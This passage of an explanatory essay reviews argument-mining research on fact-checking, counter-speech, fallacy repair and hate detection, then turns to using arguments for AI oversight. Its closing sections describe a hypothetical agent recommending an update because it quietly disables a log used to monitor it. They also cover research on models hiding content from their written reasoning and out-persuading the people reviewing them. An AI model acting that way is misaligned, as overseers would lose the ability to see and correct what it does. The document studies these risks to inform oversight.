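2. The program looks up the people, places and organisations in the text in Wikidata, a public database, and adds numbers that represent how they are connected.
3. A classifier uses both sets of numbers to predict PolitiFact's verdict.
4. During training, a second classifier learns to predict whether one part of the text supports or attacks another, fully or partially.
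5. The program averages the errors of the two classifiers and adjusts both to reduce that average. What it learns about support and attack can therefore improve the verdicts.

The table gives the F1 scores with and without steps 4 and 5. In the rows marked "automatic", an argument-mining program supplied the links.

| Test | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact, six verdicts, links marked by people | 0.36 | 0.42 |
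| PolitiFact, true or false, links marked by people | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| PolitiFact, six verdicts, automatic | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| PolitiFact, true or false, automatic | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Headlines matched with articles, automatic | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| COVID-19 claims, automatic | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The links help in every row, but the gain on the six-point scale nearly disappears when a program has to find them. That gain was larger (0.41 to 0.45) on the data the team used for tuning, so the true gain may lie between the two. On the headlines and the COVID-19 claims, the method did almost as well as the best specialised systems.

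Most of the benefit of the links comes from the partial ones. When Wang and colleagues merged these with full support and attack, the six-verdict score fell from 0.42 to 0.33, lower than with no links. Partial links are also the hardest for people to label. The two annotators began with a kappa of 0.48 for links and reached 0.61 only after two rounds of discussion. One of them then labelled the rest of the collection alone.

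Some mistakes come from missing background knowledge. For example, the program labeled as true a false statement that Ronald Reagan faced a worse recession than the one of 2009. The accompanying justification gives an economic index only for 2008 and 2009. A person knows that Reagan governed decades earlier and can see how the figures bear on the claim.

Wang and colleagues also tried GPT-3, a very old OpenAI model, with 20 worked examples for each verdict. Its six-verdict score rose from 0.28 to 0.36 when the examples spelled out supports and attacks, and the model then wrote an argument for each verdict. They present these arguments as a way to make fact-checking more transparent. However, the required format puts the verdict before the argument, and the scores were the same whether or not the model wrote an argument. The argument therefore cannot have produced the verdict, so it may help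 a reader check the verdict without being a faithful explanation of it.

The larger limitation is that the program needs a fact-checker's finished reasoning to predict the conclusion, so it can't assess a new rumour that nobody has checked. A follow-up tool from the same team, described in Wang, Cabrio and Villata's *SAFE* (2025), therefore searches a collection of documents for evidence and summarises it as supports and attacks. On one benchmark it scored 0.74 with 15 retrieved pieces of evidence, compared with 0.67 for a rival system and 0.72 for a classifier given human-written articles.

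That result is encouraging but a little strange, because the 15 pieces included only 31% of the relevant evidence. Perhaps a few good pieces are enough. The classifier may also have learned which kinds of statement tend to be false, regardless of the evidence. This could be tested by giving it evidence for a different statement and seeing whether the verdict changes.

### Linking arguments to facts

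Checking a premise requires a source of facts that a program can search. Gandon's work at the institute provides part of such a source through knowledge graphs, which store facts as triples such as (fever, is a symptom of, pneumonia). Because each item has a fixed identifier, a program can identify when two articles refer to the same drug, even if they use different names for it.

Michel, Gandon, Cabrio, Villata and colleagues processed a public collection of more than 50,000 scientific articles on coronaviruses for *Covid-on-the-Web* (2020) and produced two graphs. One records the diseases, drugs and other entities that each article mentions, and links them to public databases such as Wikidata. The other contains claims, premises and links that the argument-mining tool ACTA extracted. A doctor could use the two graphs together to find the claims about a particular drug and the evidence offered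 for each, without reading every article that mentions it.

The graph records the arguments made in the articles, and early articles on COVID-19 often turned out to be wrong. ACTA was built for clinical trials, but the collection held every kind of paper, from laboratory studies to reviews, and was too large for anyone to check the output by hand.

Knowledge graphs have gaps and errors. *Kastor* (2025), by Ringwald, Gandon and colleagues, uses small language models to fill the gaps. These models need little enough computing power that a separate one can be trained for each specialised subject. The user specifies a "shape", a pattern that lists the facts wanted about a type of thing. For a person, these might be a name, a birth date and a birthplace. Few texts state all the listed facts, so Kastor considers every combination of them and picks the most suitable one for each training example.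 The model then learns to extract those facts from text, and repeated rounds of training help to correct errors in the original knowledge graph and find new facts.

The program can automatically check its output against the shape, which rejects a birth date that is not a date but cannot detect a correctly formatted date that is wrong.

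## Experiments on what language models write, and their bearing on AI safety

Researchers have no single right answer to compare a program's arguments against, so they ask people to rate the text. Sometimes they also change one condition to see whether it affects the ratings. The Côte d'Azur group has done this mostly with *counter-speech*, replies that answer hate speech with facts and reasons.

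### Guardrails

Guardrails are training or instructions that make a language model avoid harmful output. They may lead the model to condemn a hateful message without answering it, although they ought to suit counter-speech, which is polite by definition. Bonaldi, Damo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Is Safer Better?* on 227 messages from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, each with at least one premise and a conclusion.

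The researchers used Mistral Instruct v0.1, a small model from 2023 that, as far as they knew, had received no safety training. They tested it with and without Mistral's standard safety instruction, four sentences telling the model to be respectful and avoid harmful content, and changed nothing else. Seventeen graduate-level volunteers then rated 285 message-reply pairs on a scale from 1 to 5.

Cogency, meaning the amount and logical correctness of the supporting arguments, averaged 3.04 with guardrails and 3.38 without. If guardrails made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The volunteers found the two sets of replies about equally polite and suitable, and OpenAI's automatic moderation tool rated them almost equally safe.

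One post claimed that no amount of aid could civilise Black people. The guarded model's reply described the statement as harmful and unethical and ended with an appeal for a more just society. It was four sentences long, although the limit was two. The unguarded model's reply was that the claim had no scientific support, because civilisation depends on culture and cooperation.

The experiment also varied which part of the message the model had to answer. The table gives the cogency scores.

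| Part to answer | With guardrails | Without guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| No part specified | 2.78 | 3.53 |
| The weakest premise or conclusion | 3.03 | 3.22 |
| The hateful premises or conclusion | 3.06 | 3.29 |
| The implied stereotype | 3.27 | 3.48 |

Bonaldi and colleagues recommend answering the stereotype or the hateful parts of a hateful message. The evidence for this is strongest on relevance, where replies to the hateful parts scored 3.98 and untargeted replies scored 3.50. On cogency, however, the model without guardrails scored highest when it was given no target.

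The effect of guardrails is also concentrated in the first row, which accounts for roughly half of the overall gap and is the only row where the effect is statistically significant. A developer could therefore recover much of the lost cogency by telling the guarded model what to answer.

The wording of the safety instruction may also matter. The instruction was to write replies that promote "fairness and positivity", which is close to requesting the bland appeals that the raters marked down. A different instruction might have lowered the ratings less, and safety training might have different effects from any instruction.

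The same study contains a good argument for guardrails. Before the main experiment, the team gave the unguarded model 113 unsafe requests, including some for jokes about minorities, and one annotator judged 64 of the replies unsafe. The counter-speech ratings did not measure this risk, because every prompt in the main experiment asked for something benign. A public tool also has to handle requests for abusive text, so the browser-based writing assistant in *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech* (2026) has instructions to detect and reject harmful input. Bonaldi and colleagues also want to improve guardrails rather than abolish them, and they want a person to check each reply.

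Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison on a newer model, and a small model from 2023 is a poor guide to those of 2026. Two later studies offer indirect evidence. *Think Like a Person Before Responding* (2025) found refusals from only one of its models, on at most 0.9% of the inputs in one dataset, but the problem in 2024 was vague replies rather than refusals. *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026) describes a system that revises its replies for greater impact. A safety check on 360 replies found that revision did not make them less safe. This suggests that replies can be both strong and safe, though neither study compared results with guardrails on and off.

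### Repairing fallacies

*DISPUTool 3.0* (Goffredo, Dore and colleagues, 2025) labels fallacies in political debates and also rewrites them. Once the tool has found and classified a fallacy, a version of Llama 3 8B fine-tuned for the task receives the passage and the label and writes a replacement. In one example, a speaker laments the "very divisive, dark things said about Muslims", and the tool replaces this with a drier sentence about statements that have caused division and concern.

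The rewriting model was trained on 747 repaired passages. The fallacies repaired are loaded language (56%), flag-waving, and appeals to fear, pity and popular opinion. None of the passages repairs a slippery slope or a false cause, although the detector is meant to detect both. Goffredo and colleagues warn that the tool may fail on types of fallacy missing from its training data.

Emotional language is relatively easy to repair because an editor can often just cut it, but the cut may remove part of the argument. In one training example, a candidate claims to have risked a career because America's future was at stake. The repaired version drops the whole sentence, including the candidate's reason. With a slippery slope, cutting the exaggerated outcome may leave no argument at all.

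Seventeen volunteers rated 15 repaired arguments, written by the best models in the various set-ups, on a five-point scale. The average scores were 4.03 for relevance, 4.17 for suitability and 3.76 for cogency. The paper reports no ratings of the original passages, so it is unclear whether the repairs made them more cogent. The repaired text shouldn't replace the transcript, because a reader who saw only the repair might think a politician had made a better argument than they did.

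### Quality labels and effects on readers

Ratings by volunteers are slow to collect, and reading hate speech is unpleasant work. Damo, Cabrio and Villata (2025), in *Effectiveness of Counter-Speech against Abusive Content*, tried to automate the judgment. They labelled 4,214 replies on six dimensions:

- **Clarity:** the reply is logically structured and addresses the subject of the hateful message.
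- **Evidence:** it offers one or more pieces of supporting information.
- **Rebuttal:** it answers one or more specific parts of the message.
- **Fairness:** it is respectful and does not attack the author.
- **Emotional appeal:** it uses language that evokes emotion.
- **Audience adaptation:** it matches the tone and complexity of the message.

The first four dimensions use a scale from 1 to 3, and the last two are yes or no. Three doctoral students tested the guidelines on 100 examples. Their agreement was poor on most dimensions at first, but much better after discussing their disagreements and revising the guidelines. One of them then labelled the full collection.

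An ordinary BERT classifier predicted the labels with an average F1 of 0.91. A version that learned all six dimensions with some shared training reached 0.94, and one that also learned how the dimensions influence each other reached 0.96.

These scores fall sharply on unfamiliar text. Of the 4,214 replies, 3,847 come from CONAN, a collection of expert replies to anti-Muslim messages, and the other 367 come from Twitter. When Damo and colleagues trained on one source and tested on the other, the best average was 0.66 in both directions. One dimension inflates that average. Nearly every reply in both collections counts as adapted to its audience, so a classifier can score almost perfectly on this dimension by always answering yes. Without that dimension, the average is about 0.6.

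Heavy use of CONAN is a wider problem in counter-speech research. *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 74 studies of counter-speech. Close to half reused an existing dataset, and two-thirds of those used some version of CONAN.

Even a perfect classifier would only reproduce the annotator's opinion of a reply. The guidelines reward several pieces of evidence but do not mention whether the evidence is true, so a reply with two invented statistics could get the top score. Nobody tested whether high-scoring replies change readers' minds or reduce later abuse, though Damo and colleagues say future work should.

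Field experiments suggest that the difference matters. Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023), in *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, posted 753 generated replies under tweets attacking Ukrainian refugees in Poland. Among tweets with at least ten views, the replies reduced engagement by over 20%, which is an effect on the spread of the tweets and not on anyone's beliefs. Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, cite another team's experiment in which replies tailored to the hateful post could increase toxicity, while generic warnings reduced later hateful posting. A scheme that rewards specific rebuttal would presumably have scored the tailored replies higher.

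Language models, at least the older open ones, are not yet dependable substitutes for human judges either. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026) compared 12 such models with experts. Ocampo also worked on the guardrails experiment. When the models scored single replies, the best kappa was 0.19. When they chose the more coherent of two replies, one pair of models agreed with each other at 0.76, but neither exceeded 0.21 with the experts, so agreement between models is not a reliable sign of accuracy.

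### Detecting and explaining implicit hate

A moderator or a program has to find a hateful message before anyone can answer it. In 2023 Ocampo, Cabrio, Villata and a colleague found that detectors that can handle explicit hate tend to miss implicit hate. For example, "People like that always find their way to the benefits office" is hateful, although each word in it is harmless. In another paper that year, members of the group generated adversarial examples, in this case implicitly hateful messages designed to make a detector fail.

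Their 2024 study, *Unveiling the Hate*, aimed to make explanations of implicit and subtle hate both faithful and plausible. Faithfulness is harder to test here than in the X-ray example. If a message contains a slur, a researcher can delete it and run the detector again, but implied hate contains no such word. A good explanation of the benefits example would supply the missing premise, that the people in question are lazy. A moderator might well accept this explanation even if the detector had only reacted to the word "benefits". Running the detector on a harmless sentence containing the same word would help show whether it had.

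### Arguments as a means of overseeing AI

All these projects deal with harm that people do to each other, or with what a model writes when a user asks for it. AI safety researchers also worry about systems that deceive their operators or escape human control. Neither problem appears in the titles from 2016 to 2025 on Villata's publication list, in the 2024 and 2025 abstracts on Cabrio's page in an archive of language-processing research (*Elena Cabrio*), or among the other chairs' declared topics. *From Whispers to Structures*, a keynote abstract by Villata (2026), is about fallacies, disinformation and hate speech, which suggests that the group's direction has not changed since.

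The work could still help indirectly if explicit arguments let people check and contest an AI system's decisions. Cakar and Kristensson (2026), who are outside the institute, take this idea furthest in *The Argument is the Explanation*. They point out that nobody can observe the neural processes behind a colleague's decision, so people ask each other for reasons and check them. They propose treating AI the same way.

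Their system has a team of AI agents write a risk assessment. One program extracts the statements, and another decides which support or attack each other. The user can add a list of known facts, and the system flags any statement that a fact attacks and sends it back to the agents for revision. A person can therefore object to a specific point, which is an advantage over a long report with a confident conclusion.

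For the demonstration, Cakar and Kristensson chose facts that contradicted particular statements, and the system found the contradictions. This shows that the mechanism works, but not how many naturally occurring errors it would catch. On a separate collection of short texts, the classifier they deployed found only 70% of the attacks. Missing one attack can reverse the verdict of an argument graph, so a reviewer could not safely treat an unchallenged statement as sound.

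A sound argument need not be the reason for the decision, and a better classifier would not fix this deeper problem. Suppose an AI agent recommends a software update and correctly argues that it fixes a security flaw. But the agent preferred this update to a simpler one because it also switches off a log that people use to monitor the agent. Nobody has raised that point, so the argument has no attackers in the graph, and Dung's rule accepts it.

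Cakar and Kristensson accept that their method examines only the output. This is enough for some decisions. A valid mathematical proof establishes its theorem however the model found it, and a doctor who can see the X-ray can judge an argument about it on its merits. The method is much weaker when the system has information that the reviewer lacks, or can select which of many true things to mention, and deception would be most dangerous in those situations.

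### Monitoring and persuasion

An unstated motive can sometimes be found in the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning text it writes before answering. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argued that this text gives overseers a chance to spot an intention to misbehave, but that developers could easily lose that chance.

Later evidence supports the warning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests advanced models before release. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends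 in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI anticipated.

One of the institute's tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at following instructions to leave certain content out of their written reasoning, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined the same two abilities and concluded that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

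This matters for argument-based oversight because when a model needs to write down its steps to reach an answer, the text is part of the computation and therefore somewhat faithful. A model that can reach the answer without writing down its steps can produce any argument afterwards. The argument graph is then just as easy to check, but it is weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer.

The people who do the checking are another weak point. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI systems moved it 4.6 points more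 than the debaters did. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for charity.

Hackenburg and colleagues list AI systems that persuade their own auditors among the risks, but their experiments did not test this. An auditor looking for errors may be harder to persuade than a member of the public with a mild opinion on policy, and a change of opinion is not necessarily a mistake. Still, a safeguard that relies on people to recognise bad arguments looks less secure when the system under review out-argues champion debaters.

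The AI wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had practised against it disappeared. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from supplying more information than a person can match or check in the time available. An argument graph could help by splitting a long case into single claims that a reviewer could check one at a time. Researchers could test this by giving reviewers a mixture of true and false AI arguments, some as ordinary text and some as graphs, and counting how many false ones they accept in each format.
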